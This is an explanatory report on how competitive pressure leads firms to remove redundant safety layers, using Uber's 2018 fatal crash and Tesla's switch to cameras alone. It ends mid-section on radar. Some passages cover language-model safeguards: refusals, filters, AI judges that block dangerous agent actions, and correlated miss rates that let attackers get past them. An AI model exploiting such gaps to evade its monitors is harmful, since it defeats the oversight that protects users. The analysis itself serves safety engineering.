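# Competitive Pressure and the Removal of Safety Redundancy from Deployed AI Systems

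## What safety redundancy is and why a firm might remove it

Safety redundancy means having more than one independent way to prevent or limit the same harm, so that one can fail without disaster. Engineers call each of these a layer. Airliners carry duplicate or triplicate flight controls for this reason, and nuclear plants have several separate ways of cooling the reactor. AI products have layers too. A self-driving car may have two types of sensor and a human monitor, and a chatbot may have a separate filter that checks its answers. Layers add expense, delay and inconvenience, so a firm competing closely with rivals has a motive to remove some. It is hard to establish whether firms act on that motive, because a firm under competitive pressure may remove a layer for some other reason.

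### Independence, diversity and shared causes

The simplest form of redundancy is a backup. Driver assistance steers and brakes a car while the human driver stays responsible for watching the road. In such a car, automatic emergency braking backs up the driver by applying the brakes when a collision is imminent. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, with or without a human monitor, so its backup may be a second computer or a person in the driver's seat. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and may add a filter that blocks a dangerous answer if the model fails to refuse.

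A backup is fully valuable only if it is independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, aims for this independence in its robotaxi. As Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, the car can drive safely using only its cameras or only its radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and the two subsystems run in parallel. A comparable pair for a language model is a filter that checks text against a fixed list of forbidden patterns and a second AI model that reads the same text.

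Engineers pursue independence largely through diversity, by building layers on different principles. In self-driving cars, for example, lidar works in the glare and darkness that defeat cameras. Rain, snow and fog interfere with both, but radar works through them. Many self-driving cars combine all these signals into one picture of the surroundings, which is called sensor fusion. Fusion lets one sensor fill another's gaps, but it makes every sensor depend on the same software. For a language model, the pattern list and the AI reader are diverse in this sense, unlike two AI readers from the same company.

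A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several layers at once. For example, low sun can blind every camera on a car, or a request can be worded so that a language model and a filter built from the same model both treat it as harmless. In their university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. In the car example, the root cause is the sun and the coupling factor is that all the sensors are cameras. They also list shared software, procedures and maintenance staff as coupling factors.

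Organisational causes of shared failure are easy to overlook. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) describes repeated attempts to show that a failure was isolated, either by testing the backup afterwards or by pointing to small differences in its parts. These attempts often ignored an organisational fault, such as poor maintenance, that could have affected both the failed component and its backup. Similarly, a launch deadline can lead a firm to shorten testing, reduce monitoring and postpone a filter, which makes the deadline a common cause of weakness in all three safeguards.

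Experiments with software suggest that full independence is rare. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote.

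*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) offers evidence closer to the safeguards on AI products. It tested checks meant to block dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have missed 1.1%, but it missed 5.2%. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when paired with one of the judges, close to what independence would predict. The rules were therefore a better partner for that judge than the other judge was, even though they missed more on their own. However, nobody in the test was adapting attacks to the checks, the rules missed over half of the dangerous actions in a set they were not written for, and Yang's statistical test was too weak to establish independence. Combining models may also become less effective over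 time, because errors across many pairs of models grow more correlated as capability rises. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this finding to software that AI systems write, defend and test.

### Two sensors, worked through

Take a car with two sensors, each of which misses 1 hazard in 1,000. If they are fully independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that also defeats the other sensor. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The 5% is a realistic figure: according to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, yields values between 1% and 10% for sensors. The chance that both miss is the shared part plus the square of the independent part:

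0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

Together, the two sensors miss about 51 hazards in a million. Adding the second sensor has cut missed hazards roughly twentyfold, whereas a calculation that ignored shared causes would have predicted a thousandfold cut. Shared causes account for 50 of the 51 misses, so further reducing either sensor's separate faults would help very little. With a beta factor of 1%, the pair misses about 11 in a million, and with 10%, about 101.

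A second sensor also adds a second source of false alarms, in which a safeguard acts when there is no danger, such as by braking for a shadow. If either sensor can trigger braking, and each gives a false alarm 1 time in 100, the pair gives one about 2 times in 100 (1 − 0.99²). Any one layer can cause a false alarm, but a danger is missed only if every layer fails. Designers can change the balance between false alarms and misses by choosing how many sensors must agree before the car brakes. The figures below assume that false alarms are independent.

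| Arrangement | Missed hazards per million, no shared causes | Missed hazards per million, 5% shared | False alarms per 10,000 harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Two, either can brake | 1 | 51 | 199 |
| Two, both must agree | 1,999 | 1,949 | 1 |
| Three, two must agree | 3 | 53 | 3 |

Requiring two sensors to agree before raising an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles missed hazards. Three sensors with a majority vote keep both errors low, but someone has to buy, install and maintain the third, and the vote doesn't prevent failures from a cause all three share.

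A safety layer can also make a system slower and less comfortable to use. A car that brakes for shadows is unpleasant to ride in and risks being hit from behind, and a driver who tires of it may switch the system off. A car that slows whenever its sensors disagree takes longer to arrive. With language models, safety layers can lead to refusals of harmless requests, and filters add delay and need extra computing.

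Removing a layer can be sound engineering. Suppose the second sensor is another camera and shares 80% of its misses with the first. The pair misses about 800 hazards per million, against 1,000 for one camera, and false alarms still double if they remain independent. An engineer could reasonably spend the money on something else. Rausand and Lundteigen also note that some industries avoid mixing different types of equipment because it adds complexity and gives maintenance staff more ways to make mistakes.

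### The layers around a language model

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can add safety layers at every stage from training to daily use. The earliest is trained refusal, in which the developer uses ratings of the model's answers, made by people or other AI systems, to train it to turn down dangerous requests. Before release, the developer tests what the model can do and has a team attack it to find weaknesses. Outside testers, who have no stake in the launch date, may repeat some of this work. Staged release, which gives the model to a small group before everyone else, limits the damage from whatever the tests missed.

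Other protections, called runtime safeguards, work while the model is in use. An input filter screens what the user sends, an output filter screens what the model produces, and monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations so that the developer can close an account. As a backstop, developers promise to add protections or pause if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these promises if-then commitments. Developers publish them in a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections each one requires. They report the tests and safeguards for a particular model in a system card.

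Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. When they wrote, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half of the time. Adding layers helps less when their failures overlap. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case using all ten is no safer than using one.

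Some of these layers are also easier to remove unnoticed than others. Anyone who takes a car apart can see that a radar unit is missing. A week cut from a testing schedule leaves no such trace, and a developer can loosen a filter's threshold overnight without telling anyone or weaken a promise to pause by rewording it. Outsiders are therefore more likely to learn that a car has lost a layer than that a language model has, regardless of how often each happens.

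### Competition and the other explanations

A firm is under competitive pressure when it expects to lose customers, money, staff or influence to rivals if it is slower, more expensive or more cautious than they are. The pressure is strongest in a race, where arriving first or staying ahead carries a large extra reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual mechanism, in which a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, most often performance, and argue that a higher tax creates a greater incentive to skip it. Competitive pressure can also discourage a firm from removing safety layers, because where customers can observe safety and care about it, a firm with fewer layers than its rivals loses sales.

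Firms can remove safety redundancy for reasons other than competition. Even a monopolist cuts costs, and it has reason to spend too little on preventing harm from an AI system because much of that harm can fall on people who never bought it. Equipment can also be incompatible, which was Uber's reason for disabling the factory emergency braking on its test cars. Deadlines can come from within the firm, such as the end of a budget year or a demonstration promised to the board. Engineers may believe that a substitute is better, as Tesla's engineers said of cameras when the company dropped radar.

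In practice, firms act on a mix of these motives. Miller estimates that in 2019 a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company, may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's camera-based approach added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a vehicle. A firm would want a saving that large even if it had no competitors, and a firm with competitors can also use it to undercut them. Isolating the effect of competition requires knowing whether the firm would have kept the layer if its rivals had been slower or absent, which nobody can observe directly.

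### Four questions about a removal

Four questions can partly make up for the missing comparison. The questions about replacement and return follow the reasoning in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car.

Minutes or messages that mention a competitor's launch or a deadline show that the firm was under pressure when it decided to remove the redundancy, though it might have made the same decision without that pressure. A record that mentions neither is weaker evidence that there was no pressure, because people seldom write down what everyone in the room already knows.

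Whether a removed layer was replaced by something as capable bears more on harm than on motive. The NTSB reasoned that the effect of removing one layer depends on what the remaining layers can do, so the fair comparison is between the whole system before and after. Comparing the old part with the new one can mislead. For example, when Yang added a set of extra rules to the rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the rules caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had let through.

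A specific warning from someone who understood the system shows that the firm knew of the danger and accepted it, which makes an honest mistake less likely. But engineers disagree about most designs, and after an accident investigators will find a warning that proved right more easily than the many that proved wrong. A lack of warnings can mean that nobody saw a problem or that nobody dared to raise it.

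The nearest thing to an experiment is to see whether a firm restores a safety layer when competitive pressure changes. If it does so soon after a rival leaves the market, and no new technology explains the change, competition is a likely reason the firm removed the layer. Restoration after a crash is harder to interpret. It shows that the layer was feasible, but the firm may have restored it because it learned something from the crash or because a regulator required it.

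### Where the evidence comes from

Accident investigators can obtain records and testimony that no one else sees, but they study only the removals that ended in an accident. Regulators' files show what a manufacturer changed and when, and usually include the manufacturer's own explanation. Statistical studies of other industries compare many firms at once, but their results may not carry over to AI. Mathematical models of races make the logic explicit, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about rewards and risks. Experiments in which people play a race record actual choices, though the players are volunteers and the stakes are small. Measurements of what safeguards cost show how strong the incentive to remove them is, but not whether any firm did so. Company documents that tie safety commitments to rivals' conduct show what a firm reserves the right to do, which may differ from what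 it does. Staff and outside testers are closest to the decisions at frontier developers, but those who speak publicly are a self-selected few, and the developer controls much of what the testers can examine.

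## The investigation of Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The NTSB investigated for 20 months and had access to the car's sensor records, video of the person monitoring the car, and the company's explanations of its design.

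The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. By the time of the crash, Uber had cut the number of lidars, switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, limited how hard that software could brake, and reduced the crew from two people to one. Federal standards did not require emergency braking, and Arizona did not make companies apply for permission to test.

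### The last six seconds

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet (107 metres), and the lidar did so 0.4 seconds later. From then on the software kept changing its classification of her. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not establish that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

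| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification and predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, at first still, then moving along the next lane | None |
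| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles per hour, mainly because its route included a right turn just ahead. The operator braked only after the impact.

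### One lidar instead of seven

Uber's earlier test cars, Ford Fusions, had seven lidars each, while the Volvos had only one, on the roof. Reuters reported the change soon after the crash, in an article that Insurance Journal ran as *Uber Cut Back on Safety Sensors on Volvo Involved in Fatal Accidents*. At the time, Waymo's cars had six lidars and General Motors' had five. According to Velodyne, the lidar's manufacturer, a single roof unit leaves a blind zone about three metres wide around the vehicle. Former Uber employees said that the Volvo's height made the problem worse.

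Uber told Reuters that when it switched from Fords to Volvos, it also increased the number of radars on each car from seven to ten and cut the number of cameras from 20 to seven. The NTSB counted eight radars and 11 cameras on the Volvo. Neither source explains the difference, but they may have counted different sensors as part of the driving system. Both reported one lidar.

The missing lidars probably did not cause Herzberg's death. Both the radar and the remaining lidar detected her from far outside the blind zone, and the system tracked her until the crash. A car at 39 mph crosses three metres in less than a fifth of a second, so detecting her at that distance would have been too late to help. Velodyne's president, Marta Hall, told Reuters that a car needs side lidars to see pedestrians, especially at night, but her company sells lidars, and investigators had not yet published any data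 when she spoke. Extra lidars might have given the software better information for classifying Herzberg, but the NTSB did not find that they would have.

The blind zone did create a danger of other accidents. One former employee described a test run in late 2016 in which a Volvo failed to detect the lowered tailgate of a delivery truck and nearly hit it at 35 mph. In November 2018 Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. Two of them confirmed that the car did not always detect objects within a couple of metres, and a software developer said the team worried about a toddler in a parking lot.

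Uber would not tell Reuters why it had reduced the number of lidars. A former employee recalled the company saying that it "overdid it" on the Fusions, and when Uber first displayed the Volvo in September 2016, its staff pointed out the sleeker look. A company copying the leaders would have kept the extra lidars, so rivalry is not an obvious explanation. Former employees described a rush to get more cars driving more miles, which a simpler set of sensors would have made easier, but Reuters does not connect that rush to the lidar decision.

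### Volvo's emergency brake

Volvo's system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and it warned the driver before braking. Uber arranged for this system to shut down whenever its own experimental software took control, so the car had this backup only when a person was driving.

Volvo and Uber gave the same two reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the brake controller to choose between two systems if both sent it commands. These were real engineering problems, and Volvo enabled Uber to switch the system off. The NTSB accepted that the decision was "a response to technical complexities". But it criticized Uber for not replacing the full capabilities of the system it disabled, and for using software that was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions.

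Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, running 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle based on video recorded by the car. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, more than a second before Uber's software registered an emergency, and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

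Volvo had a stake in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant pace. The system's stated speed range for pedestrian detection also ended at 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the braking would have begun.

Tests with real cars make up for some of these weaknesses. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed track. The car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had already found that a Volvo saloon with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, somewhat below the speed of the car in Tempe. The NTSB concluded that the missing system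 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. This conclusion is cautious, since a track cannot reproduce everything about a particular street at night.

### Uber's limits on its own braking

Uber's software could brake without Volvo's system, but Uber had restricted its emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required slowing by more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second, the software treated the situation as an emergency and delayed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a path around it, and the operator could take over. Nothing alerted the operator to the delay. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if it could prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed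 to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid.

The delay was meant to prevent false alarms, which were common in Uber's cars. In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, former operator Ryan Kelley described a shift in December 2017 when the car braked hard for three hours for anyone walking on the pavement, leaving him with a pounding head and blurred vision. Other operators complained of headaches that day, and the manager responsible for safety suspended the route after trying it. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode before Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the back of the test car, though the NTSB did not say how many followed needless braking.

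The NTSB agreed that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system under development. But it objected to combining this delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, which left the operator as the only protection in the most dangerous situations.

The NTSB did not publish an estimate of what these limits cost in Tempe, but its data allow a rough calculation. When the software registered the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.31 metres per second. The recorded speeds put it about 22.26 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at the full 7 m/s² that Uber allowed, its speed on reaching that point would have been:

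√(19.31² − 2 × 7 × 22.26) ≈ 7.8 metres per second

That is just under 18 mph, compared with the actual 39. The car would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, giving Herzberg a little longer to walk out of its path.

Uber limited how fast braking could build up to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and had only 1.2. Under that limit, the calculated impact speed is 30 to 35 mph, depending on how much one allows for the gentle slowing already under way. Police tests at the scene showed that the car could physically brake at about 9 m/s². Immediate braking at that rate would have stopped it roughly a metre and a half short of the pedestrian. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, and a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up that margin, but the crash still appears to have been close to avoidable at this late stage.

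The calculation also shows that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because the restrictions worked together. The software would still have calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it would only have sounded its alert and begun to slow gently one second earlier. To reduce the impact substantially, Uber would have had to let the car both brake for an unavoidable crash and build up braking faster.

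### One operator instead of two

Uber's test cars used to carry two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, after installing a tablet that made the recording simpler. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of redundancy, because the second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the first to watch the road. The change also increased the remaining operator's work, since they now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A software engineer told Business Insider that this was like having a driver look at a phone 10 to 15% of the time.

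On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The agency gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and named Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

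Complacency is a well-documented problem among people who supervise machines. The NTSB cited research showing that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so they can become less attentive as the system they monitor improves. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber also had direct evidence of the problem, having used driver-facing cameras to catch 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported an infraction, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's.

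Losing the second person became more serious when Uber gave the remaining operator more responsibility in emergencies, only weeks after halving the crew. According to Business Insider, several engineers announced in an email in November 2017 that they were turning off the car's ability to make emergency manoeuvres on its own. They argued that sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers, and that the operator would already have taken over if a threat was real. Because Volvo's automatic emergency braking was also disabled, nearly every remaining protection could fail if one person stopped paying attention.

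Business Insider wrote that the engineers had completely disabled hard braking. The NTSB's later and more technical account describes a narrower restriction, under which the car could still brake at up to 7 m/s² if that would prevent a collision. Kelley's story of violent braking in December fits the NTSB's version better.

Commentators have disagreed about how much to blame the software. In a 4brad blog post, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Brad Templeton argues that every prototype regularly makes dangerous mistakes, so the primary fault lay in the arrangements for the safety driver and the technical faults were secondary. He also holds Uber's management responsible for having a negligent safety driver work alone.

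### Demonstrations, mileage and warnings

The NTSB did not mention competitors or deadlines in any of its 19 findings. This is weak evidence that they played no part, because the agency investigates how accidents happen and was not looking for commercial motives. The evidence about motive comes mainly from journalists, who often relied on anonymous sources.

Business Insider's investigation gives the fullest account. Uber's self-driving unit was spending about $600 million a year and lagged well behind its rivals. Its leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in 2017, would close it. They planned to give him a demonstration ride around April 2018 and hold a large public demonstration at the end of that year. In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end event. Two days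 later, the engineers sent their email about emergency manoeuvres.

Independent reporting supports both the ride and a deadline. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) says that Khosrowshahi cancelled a planned April visit to check on the programme in Phoenix, and cites a New York Times report that Uber had meant to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

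The link between the ride and the braking restrictions is less certain. The two-day gap suggests a connection, but the passage that Business Insider quoted from the email gives only a safety rationale. An employee pointed out to the reporters that a car limited to gentle responses would also give a smoother ride. The original article said that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part" by the wish to please the boss, but Matousek and Bort's shorter follow-up for the same outlet, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, dropped the "may". Uber's interest in smoothness also predated Khosrowshahi. International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* shows that in early 2017, months before he became chief executive, the company was already measuring how far its cars went between "bad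 experiences" such as harsh braking.

The evidence linking mileage to the removal of the second operator is firmer, because it comes from Uber. The company told the NTSB that moving to one operator was an operational decision that allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the miles that a pair of drivers could log. Test mileage had already been rising quickly. Fortune (2017) reported an increase from 5,000 miles a week in early February 2017 to just over 20,000 in early March. Kelley said that by December operators were under such pressure to keep driving that managers discouraged toilet breaks. Half a dozen employees told Business Insider that Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit, wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures, including miles driven. Uber later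 acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

Morris, again citing the New York Times, reports that Uber went ahead with a single operator despite safety concerns among its employees. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, sent an 890-word email warning Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers about safety problems. The Information published the email that December. Robbie Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that some operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes him as writing that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also wrote that operators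 had to take control every one to three miles and that the company had been slow to investigate several accidents. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that he proposed putting a second person back in each car.

This warning was specific and reached the right people, but it came about five months after Uber cut the crew, and it left the company little time to respond. The earlier objections are therefore better evidence of what managers knew when they made that decision, although much less of their content is public. The email's damage figure is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's count of 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, most of which involved another vehicle hitting Uber's. The NTSB counted only cars in autonomous mode, but the email blamed human operators as well as the technology, so its figure may include accidents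 during manual driving.

The employees' accounts as a whole warrant caution. Business Insider spoke to seven people for its first article and ten for its second, out of about 1,100 in the unit, and people with grievances are more likely to talk to reporters. In an internal survey in October 2018, 83% of the unit's staff said that it valued safety in developing the technology. But by then the company had spent months reforming itself after a death, so the survey is weak evidence of the atmosphere in 2017. Still, when staff raised the investigation at a meeting, Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, said several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

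### The rivalry with Waymo

Uber's leaders saw themselves as competing with Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project. In 2016 Uber bought a start-up founded by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had just left Google, and Waymo later sued Uber over trade secrets. At the trial in February 2018, Waymo's lawyers presented text messages from Levandowski to Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the purchase. In one, Levine and Somerville reported, Levandowski called the work a race and wrote, "Second place is first loser." In another, quoted by CBS News, he wrote of needing a strategy "to take all the shortcuts we can find". Kalanick has called self-driving cars existential for Uber and was annoyed at trailing Waymo.

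By the available measures, Uber was far behind Waymo. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* revealed that Uber's operators in Arizona were intervening about once a mile in March 2017. Waymo had reported 0.2 interventions per thousand miles in California for 2016. The real gap was smaller than these figures imply, because Waymo left out interventions that it considered routine and the two companies drove on different roads.

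Neither text message mentions a safety layer, and the word "shortcuts" could refer to many things, including the technology the lawsuit was about. The dates fit only one of the removals, the choice of the single-lidar Volvo, which Uber had made by September 2016, when Kalanick was in charge. Kalanick and Levandowski had both lost their positions before Uber removed the second operator and before the engineers sent their email about emergency manoeuvres.

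The rivalry affected both companies. Transport Topics' *Google Emails Show Internal Concern Over Losing Driverless Lead* describes a 2015 message in which Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, complained that the team had "stopped playing to win" and named Uber as the source of the worry. Yet Waymo's cars carried six lidars in 2018. The comparison is imperfect, since Waymo had started six years earlier and could more easily be patient, but it shows that the rivalry did not force both companies to make the same cuts.

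Competition may still have mattered indirectly. Uber was losing large sums, and Morris explains that many observers expected self-driving cars to solve this by eliminating drivers' pay. Because the programme was so far behind, news reports suggested closing it, which gave its leaders a reason to seek quick signs of progress. Several former employees told Reuters and Business Insider that they felt pressure to catch up. But a company with no rivals might have behaved similarly if a new chief executive had started asking what a $600 million budget was achieving. In the emails and documents these accounts describe, nobody cites a competitor's progress as a reason to remove a safety layer. The direct evidence concerns internal deadlines and targets, and competition is one plausible reason those deadlines felt so urgent.

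Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested a different motive in a statement attached to the report. He thought Uber dropped the second person because testing was going well and the tablet had made the job easier, and that the company, like its operator, had grown complacent. This is hard to reconcile with the engineers' accounts of immature software, but managers who received mostly good news about mileage could have been complacent while their engineers were alarmed.

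### The layers Uber restored

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, after an internal and an external review, with most of the missing protections in place.

| Protection | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving | Off | On |
| Uber's own braking in an emergency | Held back for one second | Immediate |
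| Hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash | No | Yes |
| Limit on how fast braking could build up | 5 m/s² per second | 20 m/s² per second |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on the operator's attention | Occasional review of video | Automatic alerts to the operator and a supervisor |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber also changed the software so that it kept a record of an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the company simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The NTSB listed no additional lidars among the technical changes, which is consistent with the view that having only one lidar was not the main problem.

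The pressure on the unit had not eased when these layers returned. Waymo and General Motors had continued testing while Uber's cars were off the road, and Uber was preparing to sell shares to the public. In September 2018, according to documents seen by Business Insider, the unit's senior managers heard that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". The layers returned because of the crash and the scrutiny that followed, including the need for Pennsylvania's permission to resume testing there. Their return is therefore weak evidence about whether competition had caused their removal, but it shows that a company still trying to catch up could operate with them. Uber's later history provides no better evidence, because the company came to rely on other developers' vehicles. Uber (2026) reports partnerships with more than 25 such developers.

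Some of the restored safety layers were easier to run under Uber's new test conditions. Uber told the NTSB that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms, but the company was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 45 mph on busier roads, needless hard braking might have become a concern again.

The conflict with Volvo's system did not depend on speed, and Uber solved it within nine months. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, which stopped the interference without making them less effective. It also worked with Volvo on rules for which system should take priority when both issued an emergency braking command. The incompatibility was therefore a good reason not to run the two systems together as they stood, but it does not explain why Uber tested on public roads before fixing it.

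## Regulators' files on Tesla's removal of radar, and sensor cuts at other firms

Like Uber, Tesla gave a technical conflict as its reason for removing a safety layer, the radar that backed up its cars' cameras. Tesla made the change in cars sold to the public rather than in a small test fleet like Uber's, and its driver assistance still relies on cameras alone. Much of the evidence of the effects comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls. The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash, can only recommend changes.

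### The move to cameras alone

Until 2021 a new Tesla had eight cameras, a forward-facing radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to measure the distance to nearby objects. In May 2021 the company announced it would stop fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America. According to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, which summarises a 2023 Washington Post investigation, Tesla soon began disabling the radar in cars it had already sold. A year later it dropped the ultrasonic sensors too.

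Tesla delivered some of the first camera-only cars with features missing or restricted. Krisher (2021), in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*, reported that the company had temporarily limited automatic steering to 75 mph and increased the cars' following distance. This suggests that the new system could not at first do everything the old one did.

Two driver-assistance products depend on these sensors. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) adds lane changes and responses to traffic signals. Despite its name, FSD requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

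### Radar in fog and glare

When the sun is low over the road, it saturates part of a camera's image sensor, and a car in that part of the picture can disappear into white. In fog, droplets scatter light from a distant car and mix it with light from everywhere else, until the car looks much like its background.

A radar sends out radio waves and times their echo. The delay gives the distance to an object, and the change in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. The waves are far longer than the width of a fog droplet or dust grain, so most of them pass through fog and dust, and sunlight doesn't affect them.

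Radar also measures distance directly, while a camera system has to estimate it. The software can compare views from two cameras, compare successive frames as the car moves, or learn from many examples how large things look at various distances. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Leaf Jiang, whose company sells a competing camera technology that compares two views, says a system that relies on learned cues may struggle to tell an adult at 50 metres from a child at 25.

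The radar in an ordinary car measures distance well, but its poor measurement of height is a serious weakness. A metal sign over the road returns a strong echo, and the radar may be unable to detect that the sign is above the car's path. The camera shows a clear road, so the software has to select which sensor to rely on.

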